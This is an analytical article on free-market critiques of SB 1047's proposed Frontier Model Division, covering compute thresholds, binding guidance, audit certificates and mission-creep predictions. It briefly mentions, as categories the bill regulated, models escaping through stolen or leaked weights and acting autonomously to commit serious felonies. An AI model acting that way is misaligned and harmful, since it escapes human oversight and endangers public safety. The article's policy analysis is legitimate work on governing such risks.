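# Free-market objections to the Frontier Model Division proposed in California's SB 1047

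## What the Frontier Model Division would have done

California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) would have created the Frontier Model Division, a state office to oversee the companies that develop the largest artificial intelligence models. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Legislators removed the division from the bill in August. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August and the Senate passed it a day later, according to the final print of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

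The division never opened, so every objection to it is a prediction. Free-market critics predicted that it would redraw its own jurisdiction and that its work would spread from catastrophes to ordinary harms. They doubted that a state office could know enough to write safety standards for so new a technology, and they expected interest groups to end up steering it. Whether those predictions were reasonable depends a good deal on which version of the bill the critics were reading. LegiScan, a legislative tracking service, lists twelve versions between February and September in *Bill Texts* (2024), and the division's powers changed between March and late June in ways that matter to the argument.

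### The bill around the division

The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored SB 1047, which in California means that they promoted it from outside the Legislature. The Senate approved the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in its staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), that the bill aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

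The bill applied to "covered models", which it defined mainly by the amount of computing used to train them, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer). According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March text, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the bill originally covered any model that was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the compute threshold, or that could reasonably be expected to match such a model on common benchmarks. By 5 June Wiener had dropped the benchmark alternative and added a requirement that the computing be worth more than $100 million at average cloud prices, as estimated by the developer. The Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used about a tenth of the threshold, so the bill covered nothing then on the market.

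Developers often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on additional data. Under the late June text, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP became the developer of a new covered model. A model fine-tuned with less compute counted as a derivative of the original, and the original developer kept some responsibility for it.

What the developer had to guard against was "critical harm". The June definition had four parts:

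- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that, acting autonomously, does what would be a serious or violent felony in a human;
- other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity".

Harm from information that anyone could already find in public did not count. (Versions up to early June spoke of a model's "hazardous capability" to enable such harms. The committee folded the two terms into one.)

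Under SB 1047, before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol, a plan for testing for critical harm and preventing it. The protocol had to name specific tests, describe them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and state the conditions for shutting the model down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

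The March and early June versions also let developers exempt a model from most of these duties. In March, a developer could make a "positive safety determination" if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability. The June version replaced this with a "limited duty exemption", which required "reasonable assurance" instead, a somewhat easier standard. Under both versions, the developer could make the judgment before training began. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Assembly committee accepted the point and removed the exemption, which ended the confusion and also made every covered model subject to the full set of duties.

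Until July, the bill let only the Attorney General sue developers. The 3 July version let the Labor Commissioner sue as well, but only over the bill's whistleblower protections. A court could impose a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model at the bill's $100 million threshold, those penalties would be at most $10 million and $30 million. The penalty did not require harm, so a developer could owe it for a deficient protocol alone. Critics of the division also objected to this pre-harm enforcement. Under the July text, however, a court could order a developer to shut down or delete a model only after death, injury or loss of property, or when there was an imminent threat to public safety.

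### The division's powers

The division would have spent much of its time receiving and reading documents. The bill required each developer to send it a copy of the safety and security protocol, and a new copy within ten business days of any change. The developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury within 30 days of a model's release and every year after that. Developers also had to report safety incidents to the division within 72 hours. These included the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numerical parameters of the trained model), a critical failure of the controls around a model, and a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request. An event counted only if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Operators of large computing clusters had to keep identifying records on any customer who bought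 enough computation to train a covered model, and give those records to the division or the Attorney General on request.

The division would review the certifications each year, publish a summary of its findings, and publish the incident reports with names removed. It could also advise the Attorney General that a developer might have broken the law. The bill gave it no authority to sue, fine anyone, stop a training run, or approve or reject a protocol. Its role in enforcement was therefore advisory, and critics who pictured its inspectors closing laboratories were mistaken.

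The division's power to issue guidance and standards was more considerable. The California Legislature's 5 June text of the bill required the division to issue whatever "guidance, standards, and best practices" were necessary to prevent unreasonable risks. These could include "more specific components of or requirements under" the developers' statutory duties. For example, the division could have specified which tests a protocol must identify to give reasonable assurance of safety, which the bill left open.

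The division would also have drafted model jury instructions, the standard wording judges use to explain the law to jurors, for cases about developers' duties. It would have submitted them to the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts and could choose whether to adopt them. The June text listed what the draft had to take into account, including how rigorous the developer's protocol was and how it compared with those of similar companies. Few regulators write jury instructions for cases under their own statute, and this one would also have advised the plaintiff.

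The division would also describe the kinds of AI event likely to amount to a state of emergency under existing California law, and the measures a governor could order in response. It would appoint an advisory committee to tell the governor when to consider proclaiming an emergency, though the bill stated that none of this limited the governor's own authority. A second committee would write testing guidelines for open-source models, which developers publish for anyone to use and modify, and would look into tax credits for people who build them. The division would fund its work by charging developers fees.

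### How the powers changed between March and late June

The table compares three versions. In the first column it follows the Senate Judiciary Committee's account of the March bill.

| | 20 March | 5 June | 20 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Department of Technology | Department of Technology | Government Operations Agency, under a new Board of Frontier Models |
| Force of guidance | Developers implement all "covered guidance" unless they can make a positive safety determination | Developers implement all "covered guidance" unless they have an exemption | Developers consider applicable guidance |
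| Auditors | Division accredits third parties to check developers against its own standards | Same, with accreditation expressly optional | Division accredits auditors; from 2028 developers need an auditor's certificate before release |
| Jury instructions | For suits by injured individuals | For suits over breaches of developers' duties | As on 5 June |
| Advisory committees | Various | One on emergencies, one on open-source AI | As on 5 June |
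| Definition of covered model | In the bill | In the bill, with guidance from the division on applying it | Division updates the compute thresholds from 2027 |
| Other services | Confidential forums where developers share safety practices; advice to the Legislature on request | Dropped | Dropped |

The division's role shrank most in guidance. Under the March and early June versions of the bill, a developer not covered by the exemption would have had to "implement all covered guidance". This included relevant safety guidance from the division and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, as well as industry best practices. The March definition also included practices that experts in universities and nonprofit organisations commonly recognised.

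The 5 June text also gave the division's guidance legal effect in other provisions. A developer's protocol had to meet any "other criteria" that the division stated in guidance. A developer claiming the exemption had to incorporate covered guidance into its reasoning. If it overlooked a risk the division had identified, the bill treated that risk as reasonably foreseeable and the exemption as unreasonable. The annual certification had to contain whatever further information the division found useful. Because breaking these duties exposed a developer to penalties, the division's guidance would have been binding despite its name.

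The Assembly committee's amendments deleted the term "covered guidance" and nearly every provision that depended on it. They substituted one sentence, which said that a developer "shall consider applicable guidance" from the division, NIST and other reputable standard-setting organisations. A developer could now read the division's recommendations, decide that they did not suit its model, and still comply with the bill.

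The division's standards still carried some weight. Developers had to take "other reasonable measures" against critical harm, and a court deciding what was reasonable would probably have looked at what the state's own specialists recommended. The division also kept its authority to spell out "requirements" under the statutory duties, which is hard to reconcile with a duty merely to consider them, and the drafters never resolved this. In July they told the division to explain in its proposed jury instructions how its own regulations should figure there. Even so, critics who called the division's standards mandatory were right about the bill of March and early June, but after 20 June that claim needed heavy qualification.

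But the amendments also gave the division the job of updating the compute thresholds by regulation, the power that free-market critics disliked most. In the same week that its guidance stopped binding developers, the division gained a say over which developers the bill covered.

That gain explains why the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection moved the division from the Department of Technology, where the bill had first placed it, to the Government Operations Agency. The department manages the state government's own computing, including its strategic plans, its technical standards and the overlap between its systems. Nothing in the Senate committee's list of the department director's duties involves regulating private companies. The department is itself part of the agency, so the division would have moved up one level on the organisation chart.

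The new Board of Frontier Models, which would supervise the division directly, mattered more. From January 2026 it would have five members. The governor would appoint three with the Senate's consent, and the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint one each. Committee staff explained that the division could now determine both who fell under the law and "how strictly to enforce compliance", and that an office with such powers needed transparency, accountability and public participation. The bill's supporters in the Assembly had therefore noticed the problem of discretion, but they responded by having a more representative body oversee the division, whereas the free-market critics would have removed the discretion.

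### The 2028 certificate and the question of licensing

Opponents of AI regulation often use the word "licensing" for the outcome they fear most, in which nobody may build or publish a powerful model without the state's permission. The Assembly committee responded in its analysis that SB 1047 "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI", but in the same document it proposed the one provision in the bill's history that came close to creating one.

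Before the committee's amendments, the division would have accredited auditors, but developers could choose whether to use them. The committee made audits compulsory from 1 January 2028. The division would set standards for auditors and accredit those who met them for three years at a time. An accredited auditor would examine whether a developer had complied with its statutory duties and, if satisfied, issue a certificate. Without the certificate, the developer could not use a covered model or make it available to the public. Releasing a model without one would have been a violation, for which the Attorney General could have sued and sought a penalty in the tens of millions of dollars for a large model.

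In ordinary legal usage, a licence is permission from a public authority to do something the law otherwise forbids. By that definition the committee's position was defensible, because no official would have decided on any particular model. A private auditor would have checked the developer's compliance with the statute, whereas in earlier versions accredited auditors would have checked compliance with standards written by the division. The certificate also applied only at release, so a company could begin training a model of any size without anyone's consent, provided it had its protections in place and had filed its protocol.

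But the distinction would have been little comfort to a developer with a finished model, which it could not lawfully sell until a state-accredited auditor approved the developer's compliance. The state would have used accreditation standards and three-year renewals to decide who could be an auditor. If the division had accredited few auditors, or accredited them late, releases would have been delayed. The bill kept the old compute thresholds in force if the division missed its deadline for updating them, but the certificate clause had no such fallback. Even with a certificate, the developer would still have faced legal risk, because the bill separately banned releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

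"Licensing" therefore fairly describes the 20 June text's rules for releasing a model, if the term includes permission granted by private auditors. It fits the rules for training poorly in every version of the bill.

The 3 July version of the bill dropped both the certificate and the division's power to accredit auditors. The certificate had been in the bill for thirteen days and would not have taken effect for another three and a half years. The new version would instead have required each developer, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year and attach the latest audit report to its annual certification. Auditors would have had to follow the profession's best practices, on which the division would issue guidance. Release no longer depended on the outcome of the audit, and an auditor who found faults would list them in the report with recommendations.

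The committee's denial holds for the versions of SB 1047 before 20 June and after 3 July, which relied on self-certification. Developers assessed their own models, swore to the result, and faced action by the Attorney General if they had judged badly. This was a real burden, especially with the risk of perjury, and the March and early June versions added to it by requiring developers to implement the division's guidance, but developers still decided whether to release their models.

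### Who the critics were

Many people opposed SB 1047, and most of them were not libertarians. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded nineteen registered opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Consumer Technology Association, the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association. They were businesses and business groups, not free-market think tanks, and they complained mainly about cost, vagueness and liability.

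The Chamber of Commerce made one argument that free-market writers share. Writing for a coalition of trade associations, it objected that the bill regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". This is model-based regulation, in which the rules apply to a model and its developer however people use the model. The alternative is to regulate conduct. Fraud is already illegal, for example, and the law can punish whoever uses an AI system to commit it. Anyone who prefers that approach will see little use for an office devoted to models, however well the Legislature designs it.

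Meta opposed the bill and had a direct interest in it, since it publishes its Llama models for others to build on. Its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told the editorial board of the Los Angeles Times (2024) that Meta agreed with Wiener's goals but worried about the bill's effect on innovation, "particularly on open source innovation". Rob Sherman, another Meta executive, wrote in a letter to lawmakers, quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024), that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist". Free-market critics said much the same about the state of the science, while Meta was making a claim about what it could be expected to comply with.

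The free-market critics proper were a smaller group, mostly at think tanks, who generally preferred competition, private standards and after-the-fact liability to rules from an agency. They included Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute. They did not agree on everything, and "libertarian" fits some of them better than others, but they all distrusted the division as an institution. Lower fees or tighter definitions might have satisfied a trade association, but these writers objected to giving an office discretion over a quickly changing technology, which better drafting would not have fixed.

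Three other organisations appear alongside the libertarian critics so often that they are easily mistaken for libertarians themselves. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked legislators in July 2024 to remove the division but supported other legal duties for companies like itself. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, shares the libertarians' dislike of rules that slow new technology but favours an active industrial policy, which libertarians generally reject. The Chamber of Progress is a technology trade group with centre-left politics. In June it argued that SB 1047 gave special treatment to the largest existing models and the models built on them, which would "entrench the largest incumbent players". A libertarian could agree with that argument, but the Chamber of Progress concluded from it that public policy should actively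 foster an abundance of competing models, open and closed.

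## The power to change which models were covered

From 2027, the Frontier Model Division would have decided by regulation how much training computation made a model subject to SB 1047. The free-market case against this power has three premises. The first is that an office that sets its own threshold sets its own jurisdiction, and will be tempted to enlarge it. The second is that developers plan large training runs long in advance, and cannot do so if the threshold may change. The third is that deciding whom a law binds is a political choice, which belongs to an elected legislature.

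All three objections have some merit, but how much harm the power could have done depends on the numbers. The bill let the division set two thresholds, one for newly trained models and one for fine-tuned models, and it included a minimum cost only for the first.

### The "similar performance" clause

Critics complained that the bill's definition of a covered model was too flexible even before the division had the power to change it. The early bill had a benchmark test as an alternative to its 10^26 FLOP test. It covered any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" (8 April text) to one trained with that much computation in 2024.

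The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected to the clause about a week after the Senate passed the bill. It thought a law confined to the largest models and the most severe risks would be "perfectly sensible", but argued that letting regulators define "similar" lost the clarity of a FLOP threshold. A smaller model might score worse than a frontier model on any given benchmark and still count as having similar general capability. The foundation asked legislators to strike the wording and said startups' fears of mission creep were valid as long as it remained. From the New World, a newsletter hostile to the bill, complained of "multiple unspecified benchmarks", and Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* reported the same criticism from others.

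The critics were right that the clause was vague, but the foundation was less careful about the details. It quoted the words "otherwise similar general capability", which do not appear in the April definition or in the one the Senate voted on in May. It was probably quoting an older draft. (The 5 June text shows the May wording as deleted.) The clause also did not appoint a regulator to define "similar". The developer would have judged first, and the Attorney General could have disputed that judgment in court, with the division advising.

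The clause had a worse fault in that it fixed the standard of comparison at 2024, while developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every year. Then a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model of 2024 with about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP in 2027 and 1.6 × 10^24 in 2030. At $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, the 2030 model would cost about $1.6 million to train. Because the clause had no minimum cost, at that rate it would have reached ordinary startups within a few years, even if officials did nothing.

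Wiener replaced the clause with the $100 million floor, as the foundation had asked. Two weeks later, the Assembly made the compute thresholds themselves adjustable.

### Why the committee wanted thresholds that could move

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the 10^26 FLOP threshold might prove too high or too low. Its staff considered it possible but unlikely that OpenAI's GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. With better data and designs, a model of 10^25 FLOP might one day be able to cause one. Or models of 10^26 FLOP might prove harmless, and in five years it could make no sense to test them rigorously when models a thousand times larger were in use. Staff added that a threshold left too low would overwhelm the division with filings.

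Frontier models were already closer to the threshold than the committee's estimate of a tenth of it. In July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) cited a figure of 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Google's Gemini Ultra, half the threshold, and expected developers to pass 10^26 within a year. On that forecast, the initial threshold would have been out of date before the division could first revise it.

Committee staff doubted more strongly that a developer could guarantee anything about a model after extensive fine-tuning. The bill would have held the original developer responsible for any copy fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly a third of the computation behind a model at the threshold. According to OpenAI's documentation, a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples. The committee converted this to roughly 200,000 tokens, the fragments of text that language models process,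 whereas GPT-4 had been trained on 13 trillion tokens according to leaked specifications that the committee admitted might be unreliable.

So the amendments told the division to reset both thresholds by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards. The committee called the division's discretion "considerably constrained". The updated definition had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards, and it had to apply to the models that posed the greatest risk of critical harm. The division also had to consider how much computation had gone into models found reasonably likely to cause such harm, what thresholds federal rules used, and what academics, industry, government bodies and open-source developers told it. (The 3 July text introduces this list of three considerations with the words "both of the following".)

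The division could have changed only the two thresholds in the definition of a covered model. The bill told it to "update the definition" and required the update to "contain" the thresholds, which might suggest that the update could contain other things as well. But the definition left only those two values for the division to set, and a California regulation cannot contradict the statute behind it. The division therefore could not have brought back the benchmark clause, added a test based on a company's revenue, or changed the $100 million floor. The committee acknowledged that the Legislature would have to act if models of 10^26 FLOP became both dangerous and cheap.

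The bill left the division subject to California's ordinary rulemaking law, which requires an agency to publish a proposed regulation, take comments and submit the result to the Office of Administrative Law. That office can reject a rule that goes beyond the statute. Anyone affected can then sue.

### What the cost floor did to the main threshold

The bill covered a newly trained model only if the computation used to train it exceeded the division's threshold and would have cost more than $100 million at market prices when training began. The computation therefore had to exceed whichever was larger, the division's threshold or the amount that $100 million would buy at those prices.

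The bill's figures of $100 million and 10^26 FLOP imply a price of $1 per 10^18 FLOP. The table applies that price to four amounts of computation.

| Computation used | Cost | Newly trained model | Fine-tune of a covered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | $100 million | Covered only above this point, however low T is | Covered from the start |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | $30 million | Never covered | Covered from the start |
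| 10^24 FLOP | $1 million | Never covered | Covered if the division lowers the fine-tuning threshold this far |
| 10^22 FLOP | $10,000 | Never covered | Covered if the division lowers the fine-tuning threshold this far |

At a training price of $100 million per 10^26 FLOP, the division could not have covered more models by cutting the main threshold to 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, would have met the new computation threshold but cost only $50 million, which was below the bill's separate $100 million cost threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* made the same point about the August version of the bill, which kept this structure. Changing the computation threshold could remove models from the law's coverage but could not add any.

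That claim is slightly too strong, because it depends on the price of computing. If computing had cost $2 per 10^18 FLOP, the floor would have been 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a lower T could have added models between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Each would still have cost over $100 million to train, so a lower T would have added a few more models from very rich companies.

Falling prices have the opposite effect. If the price halves, a developer can use 2 × 10^26 FLOP before spending $100 million, or 10^27 if the price falls to a tenth. The real boundary for new models would therefore have risen as computing got cheaper, and the division could not have lowered it. Inflation would have raised the boundary further, since the bill indexed the $100 million from 2026. For newly trained models, then, the first premise describes a very limited power. The division could have shrunk its jurisdiction by raising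 T, but it had almost no way to enlarge it.

### Ball's objection about fine-tuned models

In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball pointed out that the $100 million floor applied only to models trained from scratch. The second threshold, which determined whether a fine-tuned version of a covered model fell under the bill, depended on computation alone, and the division could change it "at will". Ball saw no reason why the division couldn't set different thresholds for different industries, or set one so low that it covered virtually any American model relevant to education or legal services.

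He had read the definition correctly. As the last column of the table shows, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have applied to a company that spent $1 million on fine-tuning, and a threshold of 10^22 FLOP to one that spent $10,000. The second company might be a small firm adapting a large model to teach algebra. It would have had all of a developer's duties, including the annual audit from 2028. If a court counted only the cost of fine-tuning, the 10 percent penalty for a first violation would have been at most $1,000, which is surely less than the audit would have cost.

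Cheaper computing loosens the rule for new models but makes this problem worse. At a tenth of the price, 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs $3 million and 10^24 costs $100,000. A fine-tuning threshold that the division never changed would therefore have reached smaller companies every year. To keep the burden on large firms, the division would have had to raise the threshold. If the legislature had written the number into the statute instead, it would have had to amend the statute to do the same.

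The division could not have changed the thresholds "at will", because it would have needed to show that a new threshold picked out the models posing the greatest risk of critical harm. It is hard to imagine a rulemaking record that would put models that tutor algebra in that class. Separate thresholds for separate industries would have faced the same problem, and would also have conflicted with the bill's wording, which asked for "the fine-tuning compute threshold" in the singular. A rule designed to protect teachers or lawyers from competition would have been easy to challenge in court.

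The criteria guarded fairly well against bad motives but much less well against excessive caution. The drafters should have worried about a low threshold defended on safety grounds, because the committee's own evidence pointed toward one. The 200,000 tokens it cited are about one part in 65 million of GPT-4's reported 13 trillion. The same share of 10^26 FLOP is about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP, which costs $1.50 at the bill's ratio of dollars to compute. No regulator would have chosen a threshold that low, but an official who wanted to go from 3 × 10^25 down to 10^23 could have cited the committee's analysis, and a court would probably have deferred to the division on such a technical question.

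The bill counted only fine-tunes of covered models, which would have limited the damage. A company that adapted a smaller open model would have stayed outside the bill at any threshold. Ball's claim about "virtually any model" therefore also depends on his argument that the largest general models will in time beat models built for particular tasks, so that most educational or legal products will run on them. If he was right, this limit would have weakened each year.

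Ball also didn't discuss who would have gained from a lower fine-tuning threshold. A company that fine-tuned a model past the threshold took over as its developer, so lowering it would have shifted responsibility from the largest companies to their customers. Officials would have heard respectable arguments for lowering it, including the committee's doubt that the original developer could guarantee the safety of a heavily retrained model.

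The 5 June text had a safer rule. It stopped treating a fine-tuned model as a derivative once fine-tuning took more than 25 percent of the computation used to train the original, so the threshold rose as models grew and no official could change it. The committee replaced this with a fixed amount of computation that the division could change, and set no minimum cost. Ball deserves credit for spotting this drafting mistake, which was easy to fix. The August amendments added a $10 million minimum cost for fine-tuning, according to the law firm Pillsbury's summary of the bill.

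### Planning around a moving line

The bill's text gives the second premise some support. The division had to revise its thresholds every year, and SB 1047's first duties applied before training began. The cost test used the market price of computing "at the start of training", but the bill had no similar rule for which year's computation threshold applied. A developer might have trained a model in 2026 with slightly less than 10^26 FLOP, spent more than $100 million on it because prices were high, and then found in 2027 that the threshold had dropped below the amount the model had used. The bill had no transitional provision to settle whether that developer had broken the law by not writing a protocol before training.

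Orrick (2024), another law firm, told clients that the bill was unlikely to affect most businesses. It correctly advised them to keep watching the bill, since the thresholds could change and the division would have to revisit the definition.

Still, some companies would have faced more uncertainty than others. A company about to spend $100 million on a training run would have treated the cost floor as its real boundary, and could have worked out on the first day whether it was above that figure. But as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, this meant knowing the market price of computing as well as the size of the run. A company fine-tuning someone else's model had no such floor and would have had to follow the division's proposals every year.

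The bill could have removed most of the difficulty by exempting models whose training had already started, or by adopting Anthropic's proposal that thresholds could only go up. The planning objection therefore applies to how the power was drafted and does not show that a regulator should never hold it. A threshold set in statute could also change, since the Legislature meets every year and can amend it.

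### How compute thresholds have aged

Developments since the veto support the committee's main reason for wanting a threshold that could change. Newsom requested *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in the month he vetoed SB 1047. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advised lawmakers to provide ways to adapt them over time and to replace the metric itself if it stopped working.

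Training runs kept growing, as expected. By June 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the computation used to train AI models, had counted more than thirty models above 10^25 FLOP and estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released that February, had exceeded 10^26. The committee had worried that the regulator would be overwhelmed by models that were no longer exceptional, and a fixed threshold does eventually lead to that.

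More efficient algorithms created the opposite problem by letting frontier models fall below the bill's computing threshold. Bommasani and colleagues listed R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, among the notable frontier models of March 2025. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the parameters and the tokens, the usual rule of thumb, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or a thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold. DeepSeek put the rental cost of the earlier model's training run at about $5.6 million, excluding prior experiments. (Those two figures imply a price of about $1.70 for every 10^18 FLOP, so the bill's ratio of cost to computation was somewhat low but of the right order of magnitude.) OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, also outperformed its predecessor GPT-4.5, though Epoch AI estimates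 that it took less computation to train.

R1 and OpenAI's o3, which is on the same list, are also reasoning models. They work through long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and they generally do better on hard problems when they can use more computation for those steps. This inference-time computing happens after training. SB 1047 counted only the computation used in training, so two companies could have run the same model with very different amounts of inference-time computing and got very different capabilities, and the bill would have treated them alike.

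This evidence counts against fixing a threshold in statute, but it is much weaker support for the particular power that SB 1047 gave the division. The division could have raised the main threshold once models of 10^26 FLOP had become commonplace and proved safe. It could not have covered a model like R1, which cost about a twentieth of the $100 million floor, or switched to a measure that took account of inference. The floor prevented the division from expanding its jurisdiction, even to cover capable models that cost less to train. Free-market critics might reasonably count that as a success, but anyone who wanted the office to track danger would have to call it a serious flaw. The committee acknowledged this problem when it conceded that the Legislature might need to revise the floor.

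### The European Commission's version of the power

The third premise, that an elected legislature should draw the line, would count against much more than SB 1047 if applied strictly, because governments routinely delegate decisions of this kind. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same 10^26 FLOP threshold for its reporting requirements, and Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, noted that the Commerce Department could adjust it. Congress had not voted on the original threshold either. The order has since been rescinded, so the European Union offers the better comparison.

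The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's figure. Developers of such models have extra duties, including testing the models and reporting serious incidents. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware.

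Formally, the Commission has more discretion than the division would have had. The Act sets no minimum cost, so lowering the threshold would immediately cover more models. The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold, using criteria such as its number of users. But developers can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose a systemic risk. SB 1047 had no equivalent after the committee removed the limited duty exemption.

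The largest difference is the legislature's power to block a change. The Commission must make the change through a delegated act, a type of regulation that either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Either body can also revoke the power altogether. SB 1047 gave the California Legislature no comparable veto, so it could have overridden the division only by passing another bill and getting the governor to sign it. A critic who cared chiefly about democratic control could have left the number adjustable and asked for a European-style veto, or for the approach California took in 2025 with SB 53, under which a state department recommends changes and the Legislature decides.

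In the first year after the Act took effect, the Commission left the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, although dozens of models had passed it by July 2025, when the Commission published guidelines on general-purpose models. For companies that modify someone else's model, the guidelines adopted a proportional test much like the one California had dropped. Such a company generally becomes responsible as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The first regulator to hold this power therefore did not use it to widen its jurisdiction or to release the models that had passed the threshold. One year is too short to show that the Commission will always be restrained.

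## Whether the division would have grown beyond catastrophic risk

Free-market critics predicted that the Frontier Model Division, though intended to prevent mass casualties, would end up dealing with jobs, schools, bias and misinformation, a drift usually called mission creep. Dean Ball gave the fullest account of how this would happen, in the Hyperdimensional essay where he also pointed out the missing cost floor for fine-tuned models. He meant the argument to apply to any regulator of AI models, and used SB 1047 as his template because it was the closest to becoming law.

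### Ball's argument and the public schools

Ball asked his readers to assume that, over ten or twenty years, AI will threaten the livelihoods of politically influential groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers. He also asked them to assume that regulators feel pressure from those groups, or from politicians who depend on them.

Ball also expected the new agency to have spare time and a need to prove its value. If AI models were producing new bioweapons and $500 million cyberattacks, the FBI would hardly leave the matter to a small state office, and if they weren't, the staff would have little to do except file paperwork.

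In a scenario Ball described, parents start teaching their children at home with AI, or move them to private schools that use AI to cut costs. Public enrolment falls, some schools close, and teachers lose their jobs. Teachers' unions are among the most powerful political groups in California, so politicians treat even the threat of this as an emergency. The division has no authority over education. But Ball expected the largest general models to beat specialised ones, so the division would already oversee the models that teach the children, and it would be the state's agency with expertise in them. Legislators and unions therefore ask it whether the models are biased, whether they follow the state curriculum, and what happens if a child asks how to make a bomb or where to find pornography.

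The division's staff would have a budget to protect and would want to look cooperative, so they would go back to the developer's safety certificate and ask whether the company could have given reasonable assurance that its model was safe. They could easily find something to doubt, because experts disagree about best practice and keep changing their minds. The division or the Attorney General would write a stern letter, and a subpoena for the company's records might follow, then a civil suit. While a judge considered the case, grateful legislators would give the division more staff and wider authority in the next session.

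The bill's paperwork would have given the division information it could have used to expand its role beyond catastrophic risk. *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains that, in the versions before 20 June, a developer that claimed an exemption had to send the division its reasoning. After the committee removed the exemption, the annual certification would have served the same purpose equally well.

### Cowen and other free-market writers

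Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University and a Bloomberg columnist, made a related but milder case before SB 1047 existed. *New laws to regulate AI would be premature*, published in autumn 2023, set out what he had told a US Senate forum. He wanted existing regulators to handle AI within their own fields, so that health regulators would deal with a chatbot's medical advice. He opposed licensing AI services as such, because licensing regimes tend "to devolve into bureaucratic or political squabbling". His objection was partly about timing, since he was willing to consider more general rules once people knew what AI was good for and where its risks lay.

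Cowen published Ball's criticism of SB 1047 on his blog, Marginal Revolution, the following April. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, Ball (2024) dismissed the bill's escaping and law-breaking models as "the stuff of science fiction". That view matters to the later essay because, if the dangers are fictional, the office policing them will certainly have time for other work.

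Other writers were blunter. A columnist for the libertarian magazine Reason, who worked for the R Street Institute, complained of "another bureaucracy" and accused government of twisting new regulatory tools to abuse people's rights. The Federalist Society's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, an article on AI licensing in general, warned that putting every use of AI under one agency would create "an economy-wide regulator". The bill did not give the division such broad authority, but Ball explained how it might acquire something similar in practice.

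Cowen's alternative has a weakness if Ball's assumptions are right. Doctors who want to keep AI out of medicine can already turn to a state medical board made up largely of doctors, and teachers can turn to education departments and the Legislature. These bodies have direct authority over medicine and teaching, so a union trying to stop AI tutors would probably go to them before it went to a division staffed by bioweapons specialists.

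### Would the staff have wanted more work?

Ball suspected that a regulator of AI models "almost guarantees" that the political system will block or hinder many useful applications. That is a strong claim for an outcome that depends on a chain of events. If the school story has five steps, each 60 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has a probability of about 8 percent. But Ball invited readers to substitute any profession they liked, and if ten professions tried independently with the same odds, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 55 percent.

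The attempts would not be independent. A court that threw out a flimsy suit brought to please teachers would also throw out the same suit if it were brought to please lawyers. Most of the argument therefore depends on two conditions that every profession's campaign would share, which are that the staff want wider work and that the law lets them do it.

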